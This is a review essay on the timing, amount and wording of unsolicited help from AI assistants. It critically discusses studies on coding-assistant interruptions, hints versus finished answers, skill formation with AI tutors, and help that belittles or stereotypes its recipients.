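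The poor result after declined edits may have little to do with timing. The developers had just turned down the AI's help when it offered more. If Nina had just said no to Tom, she would hardly have welcomed a second offer, even between slides. The offers also differed in content and appearance. After a commit, a pop-up in the corner of the screen offered to review the changes, while the other offers appeared next to the developer's cursor. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to make the same suggestion in the same form at randomly chosen moments.

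Opening the advice didn't mean that a developer found it useful, either. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable.

Developers also took less time over unsolicited suggestions. In the 33 conversations that ProAIDE started, they accepted or copied a suggestion 45.4 seconds after it appeared, on average, compared with 101.4 seconds in the 50 that they started themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the unsolicited help suited what developers were doing at the time. But most of the unsolicited suggestions were also changes ready to apply, and 15% were example snippets that developers had to adapt, compared with 42% when developers asked for help. People may also ask about harder problems than the ones an assistant finds by itself. The statistical test is doubtful too, because the researchers drew equal numbers of conversations at random and compared them as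 if they were matched pairs.

Active use fell from 18 machines on the first day to 8 on the fifth. (There were more machines than developers because the usage data include people who did not complete the study.) Developers opened about the same share of offers throughout, and the researchers conclude that repeated offers did not become less useful. But developers who were tired of the offers may have stopped taking part, which would leave mostly keen users in the later figures.

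### Showing what the assistant is doing

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a coding assistant in a more controlled setting. Eighteen computer science students each used all three. One version responded only to requests. Another watched for events, such as the student running the program, and then sent a message or edited the code. The third did the same, but also had a visible cursor, a bubble showing when it was thinking or writing, and conversations placed next to the lines of code they concerned.

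| | Waits for a request | Acts unprompted | Acts unprompted, with visible activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to interpret a response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Disruption (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Student's awareness of what the AI was doing (1 to 7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

The students saved about 15 seconds per response when the assistant acted unprompted, but they did not finish their tasks significantly sooner. Extra exchanges and broken concentration may have used up the time they saved. Some students also worried that they understood less of their own code.

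The visible activity may have helped, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Disruption fell from 4.61 to 3.78 and awareness rose from 4.17 to 5.44, but neither difference was statistically significant. Eight students said the visible cursor and bubble made the assistant easier to follow, while four found them distracting. The same version also rearranged the conversations, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

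The researchers counted a disruption when a student turned to something the assistant had done, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or undid it. About a third of these (18) happened while students were writing new code, which the researchers conclude is a bad time to step in. But writing new code also accounted for 38% of all exchanges, so it produced no more than its share of disruptions. Debugging produced far less than its share, with 26% of the exchanges but only 7% of the disruptions. Someone whose program has just failed has already stopped writing, and the error message gives the assistant something specific to help with.

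### Frequent and sparser suggestions

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) varied how often an assistant made suggestions. Each of 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and for 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions unprompted. One version of the second chatbot waited 20 seconds between sets of suggestions and showed three at a time. A more persistent version waited 5 seconds and showed five. Another version kept the 20-second wait and three suggestions, but could also preview them in the student's code.

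Among students who got the basic version, which made fewer suggestions, 90% preferred it to the ordinary chatbot. Among those who got the persistent version, 47% did, and many of the others called it distracting or annoying. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the share of tests that students' programs passed rose by 18% with the basic version and by 11.6% with the persistent one. The standard errors are 5.8 and 5.0, so the difference between the two gains could easily be chance. More frequent suggestions made the assistant much less popular without clearly making it less useful. A company that measured only output could miss this problem until people switched the assistant off.

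Students with the persistent version opened more suggestions per task than students with the sparser version (9.5 compared with 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 compared with 3.1). They copied about one in five of the suggestions they opened, compared with about one in two for the sparser version. These differences were not statistically significant, but they are what one would expect if people kept looking at suggestions out of distraction.

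Frequency may not explain all of the results. Besides showing more suggestions at once, the persistent version lacked some of the instructions that guided what the AI suggested, so its suggestions may have been worse. The ordinary chatbot couldn't see the student's code, so some of the improvement over it probably came from the assistant's access to the code and would have appeared even if the assistant had waited for students to ask.

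### Which events should prompt an offer

The assistant that Pu and colleagues built stepped in 398 times. Students most often took up its help after pasting in several lines of code (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). They ignored about half of the messages it sent when they finished a block of code, even though that is also a natural break. Many of those messages only acknowledged that the block was finished and asked whether the student needed anything else. Interruptions are less disruptive at a natural break, but they still need to offer useful help.

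Some events are also easy to misread. Programmers write comments to explain their code, and an AI can mistake a comment for an instruction. One student thought of comments as "helpful little notes for myself" and did not expect an answer. Others selected a passage of code only to help themselves concentrate on it, and the assistant took this to mean they wanted an explanation. Running a program or committing code is less ambiguous because it shows that the person wants to check something or has finished it. For Nina, similar events might be moving to another slide or playing the slideshow from the beginning.

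Several commercial coding agents now start work on a schedule or when something changes in a project. These triggers only determine when an agent looks for problems, and the agent still has to decide whether the developer needs to hear about them now. Bui and Evangelopoulos compared five such products in May 2026 and found no public documentation that any of them estimated how disruptive an interruption would be or could deliberately say nothing. Some may do so anyway, since companies do not publish everything about their products.

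### How long to let someone struggle

A pause is particularly hard to interpret. In the study by Pu and colleagues, the assistant offered help after 30 seconds without activity, on the assumption that an idle user has attention to spare. The students said they were usually thinking at those moments, and would rather try to solve a problem themselves and ask for help if they failed. Yet the assistant in the study by Chen and colleagues made suggestions after a pause of only 5 seconds, and most students liked the sparser version. The difference may lie in how much attention the suggestions required. Chen's students saw one-line summaries in a side panel and could leave them unopened, while Pu's students got chat messages and sometimes found the assistant editing their code. An assistant can step in sooner if its suggestions are easy to ignore.

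Repeated errors are better evidence that somebody is stuck than a pause is. Chen's assistant made suggestions immediately after a program failed, and several of Pu's students wanted help at that point. Two did not, because they feared that the assistant would introduce more errors. A designer could satisfy both groups by having the assistant show a small, silent sign after the first failure that help is available, and make an offer only if the same error recurs. Nobody has established how many failures or minutes should pass before the offer, and the best number probably depends on whether the person is trying to learn or to meet a deadline.

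Both teams also gave users some influence over the wait. Students in Chen's study could press a button to get suggestions sooner. When students in Pu's study ignored an offer and stayed idle, the assistant added another 30 seconds to its wait before trying again.

### Holding suggestions back

Bailey and Konstan advise designers to hold a message until the user's next natural break, with a time limit in case no break comes. In their experiment, this delayed messages by only a few seconds. An urgent message can go out at the next small break, and a less urgent one can wait for a bigger break. However, participants found interruptions more annoying after finishing a difficult task than after finishing an easy one, and one participant wanted to rest first. An assistant might do better to wait a little longer after difficult tasks.

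The assistant can wait to mention Nina's out-of-date figure until she finishes her sixth slide, and probably until she has a full draft, as long as it tells her before she sends the deck. It should speak up sooner if she is copying the figure into one slide after another, because each copy gives her more to correct. Before speaking up, it should check that the problem still exists, since she may have corrected the figure or deleted the slide. Chen's assistant similarly dropped a suggestion if the student began typing before the suggestion was ready.

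If the assistant finds four outdated figures while Nina is writing, it can list them in one message when she has finished, so that it interrupts her once instead of four times. If Bailey and Konstan are right that people hold attention in reserve for interruptions, waiting would also help her concentrate while she writes, provided she knows that the assistant will wait. But none of these experiments compared grouped suggestions with the same suggestions made separately, and the assistant that Chen's students disliked also showed more suggestions at a time. A long list can make the one item that matters easy to miss. If one of the four figures changes the deck's recommendation to the client, the assistant should put it first or mention it separately.

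### How bad timing shows up in usage logs

The clearest sign of bad timing is a rejection so quick that the user can't have read the suggestion. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) analysed two months of data from nine developers using a tool that suggests code as they type. It defines a "blind rejection" as one made within 0.3 seconds. This typically happens when a suggestion appears just as the developer starts typing again.

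When the tool showed suggestions without a delay, developers accepted 4.9% of them and blindly rejected 8.3%. With a fixed delay, they accepted 15.4%. The researchers then let the delay vary between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds during coding and between 1.0 and 1.6 seconds during debugging. The delay became shorter when a developer had recently accepted more suggestions and longer when they had accepted fewer. Acceptance rose to 18.6%, and blind rejections fell to 0.36%. The three versions were tested one after another, so some of the improvement may have come from developers getting used to the tool. But practice alone is unlikely to explain why blind rejections almost disappeared.

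A higher acceptance rate does not necessarily mean that people are getting more help. Suppose the tool shows 1,000 suggestions without a delay and developers accept 49. Al Awad and colleagues report that better timing reduced the load on their servers by 75%. If that means the tool shows only 250 suggestions, and developers accept 18.6% of them, they accept about 47. They get almost as much help as before, but have about 200 unwanted suggestions to deal with instead of 950. That is a benefit, but a manager who saw only the acceptance rate might think the tool had become nearly four times as useful.

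Other signs are harder to interpret. Users may open many suggestions but use few, as Chen's students did with the persistent assistant, or accept an edit and soon undo it. They may also dismiss most offers that follow a particular event, as Kuo's developers did after declining an edit. Bad suggestions can produce all these patterns even when the timing is good. A designer can start to tell bad timing from bad suggestions by comparing how people respond to the same kind of suggestion at different moments. If developers reject advice about error handling while writing code but accept it after a commit, the timing is more likely to be the problem. If they reject it at both moments, the problem is probably the advice itself.

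An assistant that learns from rejections needs to distinguish bad timing from disagreement with its advice. Before the field study, Kuo and colleagues watched seven developers use an early version of ProAIDE and found that the developers often rejected a suggestion because they were moving on to another task, not because they disagreed with it. If the assistant had treated every rejection as disagreement, it would have stopped making suggestions that the developers might have welcomed later.

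## Choosing between a hint, an answer and finished work

An assistant that waits for the right moment still has to decide how much to do. If it finds an outdated sales figure on Nina's second slide, it can give her a hint by suggesting she check the slide, an answer by telling her the current figure, or finished work by correcting the figure, redrawing the chart and changing the headline to match. The finished slide saves her the most time today, but it may leave her less able or less willing to make the next one herself.

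Help can make people feel less competent, make them try less, or leave them performing worse once it is gone. Any of these harms can happen without the others. Someone who copies answers from a chatbot may feel capable until the exam, and a child who takes a hint as an insult may still solve the next puzzle.

### Hints, answers and children's confidence

In their puzzle experiments, Sierksma and Brummelman gave 619 children the same made-up score on six puzzles. On a seventh puzzle, they randomly gave each child the correct answer, a hint or no help. The hint was that each shape should occur three times, so the child could look for one that didn't. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and methods for all three experiments.

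The children then rated themselves and the task on a six-point scale of smiley faces. The pooled results of the three experiments, compared with no help, were as follows.

| | After the answer | After a hint |
|---|---|---|
| "I am good at the block test" | 0.32 lower | 0.29 lower |
| How much help the child felt they needed | 0.81 higher | 0.72 higher |
| "I like the block test" | 0.24 lower | 0.10 lower (not significant) |

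A hint lowered the children's confidence about as much as the answer did. Parents and teachers often prefer hints because they think a child will take one to mean "you can do this", but these children seem to have noticed mainly that somebody thought they needed help. The drop of 0.3 points was about a third of the typical spread between children, and average ratings stayed above 4 out of 6.

The children disliked getting the answer more than getting a hint, and they were less likely to report it accurately. When the researchers asked what help they had received, 26% of those given the answer misreported it, compared with 12% of those given a hint and 5% of those given no help. Of the 53 children who misreported getting the answer, 32 said they got no help and 21 said they got a hint. Sierksma and Brummelman suspect the children misreported it out of shame, but they did not measure shame.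 Some children may also have worked out the answer before the computer gave it to them, and so not thought of it as help.

The pooled figures combine experiments with very different results. In the first, with 251 children at a science museum, confidence fell by 0.59 points after the answer and 0.42 after a hint. The second, with 194 children on Zoom, found no reliable effect on confidence or on liking the task, although the children again disliked getting the answer and often misreported it. In the third, with 174 children back at the museum, confidence at the puzzles fell by 0.28 points after the answer and 0.23 after a hint, but neither drop was statistically significant.

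The researchers attribute the second result to the pandemic and to the use of a video call instead of face-to-face contact. The video call is the better explanation, because the first experiment also took place during the pandemic, in July and August 2020. If it is right, help from a program on a screen may also hurt less. The difference between the two results could also be due to chance.

The children in the comparison group heard that a researcher had looked at their answers and decided they needed no help. This small compliment may have raised their confidence and accounted for part of the 0.3-point gap. Nina gets no such compliment when an assistant stays silent, so the gap in confidence between a hint and silence may be smaller for her than it was for these children.

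### When help makes people try less

Lower confidence did not reliably make the children try less. In the first experiment, 78% wanted to do another puzzle, and help made no significant difference. In the other two, Sierksma and Brummelman let children choose between easy and difficult puzzles for their next four, telling them that they might make many mistakes on the difficult ones but would learn a lot. Help made no difference to these choices in the second experiment. In the third, children chose 0.78 fewer difficult puzzles after getting the answer and 0.73 fewer after a hint, which are substantial drops given that the average was 1.82.

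The researchers also timed how long children worked on a puzzle that, unknown to them, had no solution. Children spent about a minute on average, and help did not significantly change this in either experiment. Children who avoid hard puzzles may therefore be as persistent as other children once they have started one.

Leonard and colleagues (2021), whose work Sierksma and Brummelman review, found that help did reduce persistence. Four- and five-year-olds gave up sooner on a later task after an adult told them "this is hard, why don't I just do it for you". The result in Sierksma and Brummelman's experiments may have differed because no adult sat beside the children, so they had less reason to expect someone to take over. If that is why they kept going, an assistant that is always present and ready to take over could reduce effort even if it never lowers anyone's confidence.

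Older adults can lose out in the same way. In a trial reported in 1982, Avorn and Langer randomly assigned nursing-home residents to get hands-on help with a simple jigsaw puzzle, spoken encouragement, or neither. When the residents later worked alone, those who had been helped did worse than before, while those who had only been encouraged did better. The trial measured unaided performance, which the experiments with children did not, but it doesn't show why the helped residents did worse. They may have had less practice, or they may have concluded from the help that they could no longer do the task.

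### Teaching and taking over at work

Nadler distinguished between giving people the tools to solve a problem and giving them the full solution, which has led to a series of workplace studies. Researchers call the first "autonomous" help and the second "dependent" help. Tom's rewrite was dependent help, while showing Nina how to restructure the deck would have been autonomous.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Teach Me Fishing or Give Me the Fish*, asked 350 employees in China how much autonomous and dependent help they had received from coworkers in the past month. Two weeks later, the employees reported what the help had made them think about, and their supervisors rated their performance. Employees who got more autonomous help paid more attention to how they did their tasks, while those who got more dependent help worried more about how they came across to colleagues. Employees who paid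 more attention to their tasks tended to get higher performance ratings, and those who worried more about appearances tended to get lower ones.

The paper concludes that dependent help reduces performance, but the effect it reports is tiny. Each extra point of dependent help on a five-point scale was associated with 0.26 points more worry about appearances, and each extra point of worry with 0.12 points lower performance. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.03 points on a five-point scale, too small for a supervisor to notice. The plain correlation between dependent help and performance was 0.04, which is practically zero and positive.

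Autonomous help had a correlation of 0.19 with supervisors' ratings of performance, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that coworkers may be more willing to teach people who are already good at their jobs. The supervisors were also rating people who still had helpful coworkers, so an employee who had come to depend on a coworker could get a good rating for as long as that coworker stayed.

More surprisingly, dependent help was linked to more worry about appearances when employees thought their coworkers meant well, but hardly at all when they didn't. Nina can dismiss a rewrite by a colleague who is showing off, but if Tom is plainly being kind, it is harder for her not to think he believes she needed the help.

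Earlier research is mixed on whether taking over makes people feel less competent. Of the studies Tan and colleagues summarise, one found that dependent help lowered employees' belief in their abilities, while another found that it raised men's sense of competence but not women's. These inconsistent results don't justify a general rule against providing finished work in the office.

### The assistance dilemma

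Withholding help does harm too. A learner without it may spend an hour looking for a missing bracket, practise the wrong method, or give up. But help can also take away the practice that would have taught her. Koedinger and Aleven, who studied computer tutors, named this the assistance dilemma in 2007. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, an encyclopedia-style entry, argues that the best amount of help depends on what the teaching is meant to achieve and what the student already knows, so neither more help nor less is always better.

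VanLehn (2007) describes a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton of young children learning to put together a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to take the next step. Three tutors mostly showed the child the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". The right amount of information changes as people learn. For example, the hint "Check what the formula divides by" helps only someone who knows what a growth rate is.

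For work, the dilemma can be expressed in minutes. Suppose Nina needs a kind of chart she has never made. With hints, she takes 25 minutes, and could make a similar chart alone in 10 minutes next time. If the assistant makes the chart, she spends 5 minutes asking for it and checking it, but would need 20 minutes to make the next one alone. If she later makes n charts without help, and doesn't get any faster, the total times are:

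- 25 + 10n minutes if she starts with hints
- 5 + 20n minutes if she starts with a finished chart

These are equal when n = 2, so the hints save time from the third chart onwards. But if the assistant will also make every later chart in 5 minutes, she never gets back the extra 20 minutes she spent learning.

Practice is still useful to someone with a capable assistant. Nina's 5 minutes include checking the chart, and someone who has never made one like it may not see that it is wrong. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gives this as a reason for studying how programmers learn, saying that people will still need the skill to catch errors and oversee what AI produces.

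### Practising with AI, then working without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised maths with or without AI. Some used GPT Base, which worked like an ordinary chatbot. Others used GPT Tutor, which had hints from teachers and instructions not to give the answer away. A third group had no AI. During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm.

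GPT Tutor's results offer modest support for giving hints. Students who used it more than doubled their practice grades but did no better in the exam than students who had practised alone. A school that looked only at practice grades would have badly misjudged both versions.

Adults learning a professional skill can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them knew. The engineers completed two programming tasks, either with an AI assistant or by hand, and then took a quiz on the library. Those with AI averaged 50% and those without averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group's average was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower, though news reports called it "17 percent lower".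 The effect size (d) was 0.74. On average, the AI group did not finish significantly faster.

How developers used the AI seems to have mattered. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the developers chose how to use it, and those who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or more experienced, and would perhaps have done well anyway. The experiment also had only 52 developers, so only a handful used the AI in each way.

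Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured both performance and effort in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their first experiment, 354 adults did 15 fraction problems online. For the first 12, some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the sidebar version solved 57% and skipped 20%, while those who never had AI solved 74% and skipped 11%. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so skipping is a fairly good sign of not wanting to try.

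The first experiment probably exaggerated the gap, as the researchers recognise. They left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more people who were bad at fractions remained in the AI group.

The second experiment, which analyzed data from 585 people, fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% with earlier AI help, 77% without). The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points (10% and 7%) and was no longer statistically significant. A six-point gap after about 15 minutes is still worth taking seriously, but the evidence that AI made people give up is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

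The researchers also asked the people with AI how they had used it.

| Use of AI on the earlier problems | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly to get answers (189 people) | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification (82 people) | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it (37 people) | 89% | 7% |
| Had no access to it (277 people) | 77% | 7% |

Asking for answers may not have caused the damage, and hints may not have been harmless, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. In the last two rows, neither group got any help from AI, yet those who had turned it down scored 12 points higher than those who never had the choice. People who ignore an available answer are probably more able or more determined to begin with, and people who ask for one may be less so. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but those were a poor test of determination.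 To find out what hints do, researchers have to assign them at random, as Bastani and colleagues did.

All these experiments compare people who used AI with people who did the same work themselves and so got more practice. If the AI users do worse, they have learned less than the other group, but they haven't necessarily lost an ability they already had. Avorn and Langer's nursing-home residents did worse than they themselves had done earlier, which is more alarming. Nina has made slides for years, so she misses little practice she needs if an assistant finishes one chart for her, while a new colleague who never gets to make a chart misses much more.

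### A tutor in real classrooms

An AI tutor raised test scores in a much larger trial in Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes eight weeks of maths lessons for 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Half of the classrooms were chosen at random to use the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini, and their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than the others', enough to move a median student to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

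Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2%, and students seldom sought one. They also used it in pairs, in lessons their teachers had planned, with a class discussion afterwards. The trial tested all of this together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from withholding answers. Google, which makes Gemini, helped run the trial and reported that the teachers' contributions were as essential as the AI.

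Students who were already good at maths gained most. The benefit grew by about 0.20 for each standard deviation a student started above average. If that trend is linear, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below gained only about 0.06. This fits the assistance dilemma, since students need some knowledge to use a guiding question, although weaker reading or less experience with computers could also explain it.

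GPT Tutor also held back answers but did not raise exam scores in Turkey, so holding back answers alone probably doesn't explain the gain in Sierra Leone. The two trials differed in the students' ages, the lessons and the AI model. These results and the harm from GPT Base make it hard to argue that AI tutoring is good or bad for learning in general.

### What these trials can't show about unsolicited help

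In almost all of these AI trials, people could request help or a teacher had scheduled it, so the trials show how help affects skill but not whether unsolicited help affects it differently. The experiments with children did study unsolicited help, but they measured confidence and effort, not skill. Mojaverian's experiment, which used human helpers rather than AI, comes closest to testing the difference. Students did better on a second task if they had been able to ask for help on the first than if they had received it without asking.

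Unsolicited help from AI could be worse for learning than requested help, because it may arrive before someone has tried. But it could also be better, because an assistant that offers help unasked can choose to give a hint, while one that has been asked for the answer is less free to do so. When Liu and colleagues let people use AI as they liked, 61% used it mainly to get answers.

Companies are unlikely to find out from their usage data how AI help affects what people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that such data cover huge numbers of people but record the work they do with AI, not what they are learning to do without it. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding skills across society, and the trials so far wouldn't support that claim.

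### How much help for which goal

Designers still have to choose how much help to give, and it makes sense to base that choice on what the user wants from the task. The following guide, which nobody has tested as a whole, applies the results above to one small job with different goals.

Nina has a slide on sales growth in six regions. Sales in the first region rose from 80 to 100, which the slide gives as 20% growth. Her spreadsheet divided the increase by the new figure (20 / 100) instead of the old one (20 / 80), which would have given the correct growth of 25%. The other five regions have the same mistake, and her headline is "Steady growth of 20%".

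| Nina's goal | What the assistant gives her | What it leaves to her |
|---|---|---|
| To learn | A hint: check which year's sales the formula divides by | Finding the mistake and correcting all six regions |
| To finish | A corrected copy of the table and chart, with a suggested headline and a note of what was wrong | Checking one region and accepting the changes |
| To stay in charge | The answer: growth in the first region is 25%, and the other five have the same mistake | Whether to change the slide, and what the headline should claim |

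If Nina is new to this kind of analysis and wants to learn it, she needs to do some of the work. If the hint isn't enough, the assistant can work through an example with other numbers: from 50 to 60 is an increase of 10, and 10 / 50 is 20%. She then has to apply the method to her own figures. If she is still stuck, the assistant should give her the answer for the first region and let her do the other five. It should start with a hint to give her practice, not to protect her confidence, because hints protected the children's confidence no better than answers did.

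If the deck is due in 20 minutes and she only wants to finish, hints would waste her time. The assistant should do all six calculations in a copy, so that she keeps her own version. It should still include the note, so that she can check the result with one sum. She will probably learn little from this, but that may be acceptable on a busy Friday.

Staying in charge is a different goal from learning. Nina may know how to calculate growth and have made a slip. A hint would make her hunt for something the assistant already knows, and a rewritten slide would take over her argument. The assistant can give her the correct figure because the arithmetic has one right answer, but the headline depends on what she wants to say, and she may prefer to stress the strongest region or drop the slide. In Ghosh and colleagues' meeting experiment, people felt much less autonomy when a competent AI spoke up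 unprompted than when an incompetent one did, so good suggestions need particular care when the user wants to stay in charge.

A person's goals can change within an hour, and the assistant often won't know which one applies. If there is time, it should start with less help. It can follow a hint with the answer a few seconds later, or an answer with an offer to correct all six regions, but Nina can't work out for herself an answer she has already read. However, she may click straight through to the answer even on days when she wants to learn. On those days, she could have the assistant hold the answer back until she has tried once.

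## Wording an offer so that it does not belittle

Nina's slide has six wrong growth figures. Suppose an assistant offers to correct them by saying, "You seem to be struggling with percentages. Don't worry, this is an easy one! Let me fix it for you." The corrections would be right, and she needs them before Monday, but the message implies that she is bad at something most people find easy.

### Help with a reproach attached

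Coworkers can also belittle the people they help. *Dysfunctional Social Support* (Semmer, Kälin and colleagues, 2025) measures this with eight questions about help that is well meant but implies something unflattering about the recipient. The questions leave out bad advice and other help that fails, so the score reflects the manner of the help more than its quality. The behaviours range from openly offensive ones, such as adding reproaches, to milder ones, such as expecting endless thanks, not really listening, or suggesting a solution too early.

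In 2007, 468 employees in Switzerland rated how often people at work helped them in these ways, from 1 (almost never) to 7 (almost always). The average rating was 2.27. Employees who reported more of this help were less satisfied with their jobs (a correlation of −.35) and more irritable because of work (.28). They also reported more disputes and other friction at work (.47), which could explain much of why they were less satisfied and more irritable.

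Semmer and colleagues therefore controlled for friction, workload, personality and ordinary support. Belittling help then explained only about 1% of the differences in irritation, physical complaints, job satisfaction and attitude to life, and had no reliable link with wanting to quit. Employees who received one standard deviation more belittling help than average were about 0.13 points more irritable on a seven-point scale.

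The researchers also adjusted for how people had felt in the previous survey, and argue that strain is therefore unlikely to have caused the reports of belittling help. But that survey was six years earlier, so someone who became irritable in 2006 could easily have heard reproaches in her colleagues' help in 2007. The study links belittling help to slightly more strain but does not show which came first.

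For a designer, the list of behaviours is more useful than the numbers. A pop-up that announces it has saved Nina 12 minutes and asks for a rating comes close to expecting thanks. An assistant that offers to redo her chart before it knows what the chart is for suggests a solution too early. Semmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people value advice more when the adviser has first acknowledged the problem and asked about it. A cheerful tone isn't enough, because feedback that dwells on minor mistakes can offend even when it is friendly.

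### Whether the helper seems willing

Recipients also consider why somebody is helping. Weinstein, DeHaan and Ryan (2010), in *Attributing autonomous versus introjected motivation to helpers and the recipient experience*, had students imagine being helped in situations such as getting lost in a strange city. One sentence in each story gave the helper's motive. A willing helper cared about the traveller and wanted to help, while a dutiful one would have felt like a bad person if she hadn't helped. In their third study, 120 students also read a story that gave no motive. Both scales below run from 1 to 5.

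| | Willing helper | No motive given | Dutiful helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 4.43 | 4.12 | 3.80 |
| Closeness to the helper | 3.54 | 3.26 | 2.51 |

Seeming to help out of duty reduced closeness by 0.75 points, while seeming willing added only 0.28. If this holds for software, removing a grudging phrase should matter more than adding an enthusiastic one. The pattern is less clear for gratitude, because the difference between a dutiful helper and one with no stated motive was not reliable once the researchers accounted for other impressions, such as how much the helper had sacrificed.

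Students learned the helper's feelings directly from the stories, but real recipients have to guess them. The lost traveller had also asked for directions, so her story provides little evidence about unsolicited help.

Takebe and Murata (2017), in *Perceived Autonomous Help and Recipients' Well-Being*, tested real help that nobody had requested. Japanese students copied 1,000 letters by hand on ten sheets, supposedly while a partner did another task in a different room. After a few minutes, the experimenter said that the partner had finished early and asked to take three of the sheets. Some students heard that the partner wanted to help, and others that the researchers had decided to ask the partner to help. There was no partner, so everyone got the same help.

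Among the 35 students analysed, the partner's willingness to help made no significant difference on average to mood or self-esteem. It did seem to matter to students who worry about returning gifts. Their estimated negative feelings were 2.01 on a seven-point scale when the partner had volunteered and 3.02 when the researchers had arranged the help. Students with little need for close relationships tended to react the opposite way. Their estimated self-esteem was 3.23 out of 5 after willing help and 3.70 after arranged help, but this difference was not statistically significant. With so few students, either result could be due to chance. Even the students who had heard that the partner wanted to help were not convinced, rating the partner's willingness at only 3.94 out of 8.

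Takebe and Murata suggest telling people who worry about debts that help is given willingly, and telling people who keep their distance that it was arranged. An assistant that followed this advice would have to guess its users' personalities and then invent a motive to suit each one.

Helpers also reveal their attitude through the emotions they show. Washington State University's *Emotional expressions shape how help is received in the workplace* describes three studies and a pilot in which Stephen Lee and Michael Johnson compared gratitude and sympathy with pride and contempt. Some participants recalled real help, some read about a coworker, and others took part in a laboratory task. The Foster School of Business's *Why Do We (Sometimes) Resent Help at Work* reports that business students in the laboratory watched a video in which an actor, whom they took for a fellow student, gave advice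 on a complex case study about a museum. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see one of the four emotions.

Helpers who showed gratitude or sympathy seemed more sincere and less self-interested. Students who thought the helper meant well expected a better relationship and were more willing to return the favour. This is good evidence that people can take the same advice differently depending on the emotion the helper shows. But every helper in the videos showed one of the four emotions, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the benefit of warmth and how much from the harm of contempt.

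Copying the warm phrases into software would be risky. The Foster School's example of sympathy is "I'm sorry this is so difficult. Can I lend a hand?" That suits someone who is plainly stuck, as the students with the museum case may have been. Nina doesn't know that her figures are wrong, so an assistant that offered her sympathy would imply that she was struggling when she thought she was doing fine.

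Users may not believe in a program's goodwill. *It's the Thought That Counts* proposes that people are more inclined to return help when they think the helper acted out of liking for them than when they think the helper was performing a role or weighing costs and benefits. A program always helps because somebody built it to, whether or not it says it is delighted to help.

### Help based on a guess about someone's group

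Even carefully worded help can insult the recipient if she suspects that the helper was judging a group she belongs to. In *Social Stigma and the Potential Costs of Assumptive Help*, Schneider and colleagues (1996) studied "assumptive help", which they define as unsolicited help given without evidence that the particular person needs it. They predicted that such help from a white peer would lower Black students' self-esteem, and would lower it more than it lowered white students'. Their measure of self-esteem based on competence supported this prediction.

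A Black student who gets help from a white student without showing any need for it has reason to suspect that the helper assumed she was less able because she is Black. A white student who gets the same help from the same person has less reason to suspect this. *Intergroup Helping as Status Relations* (Nadler and Halabi, 2006) describes a similar result from Israel, where Arab participants rated themselves lower after help from a Jewish helper than from an Arab one.

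Nadler and Halabi's own first experiment suggests that the group needn't even have a history. They told 67 students that a test of perception had placed them in a category of people who were worse at integrating information. Some then received solutions to four word puzzles, with a note from a supposed member of the better category that read "It seems that you're having some difficulty—let me help". Students reacted badly to this help when they had heard that people's categories could change between tests. Nadler and Halabi propose that people who see a chance of becoming equals don't want to depend on the group above them.

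An assistant that profiles its users can easily give assumptive help. Suppose it guesses from Nina's surname that English is not her first language and offers to polish her wording, and that 30% of users with that profile want such help. In the earlier calendar example, 30% would be enough for the assistant to act if the designer ignored self-threat, but not if the designer counted it. Even users who want the help might resent being offered it because of their surname. A guess based on group membership is weak evidence of what one person wants, and it probably also makes the offer more hurtful.

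The slides are better evidence than a surname of whether someone needs help with grammar. If five sentences contain grammatical mistakes, the assistant can offer to correct those five sentences, and make the same offer to anyone whose slides contain them. Removing surnames from the data may not be enough, because a system that learns from past acceptances can pick up the same pattern from a keyboard setting or a postcode. A developer can check for this by submitting identical slides under different names and settings and comparing the offers.

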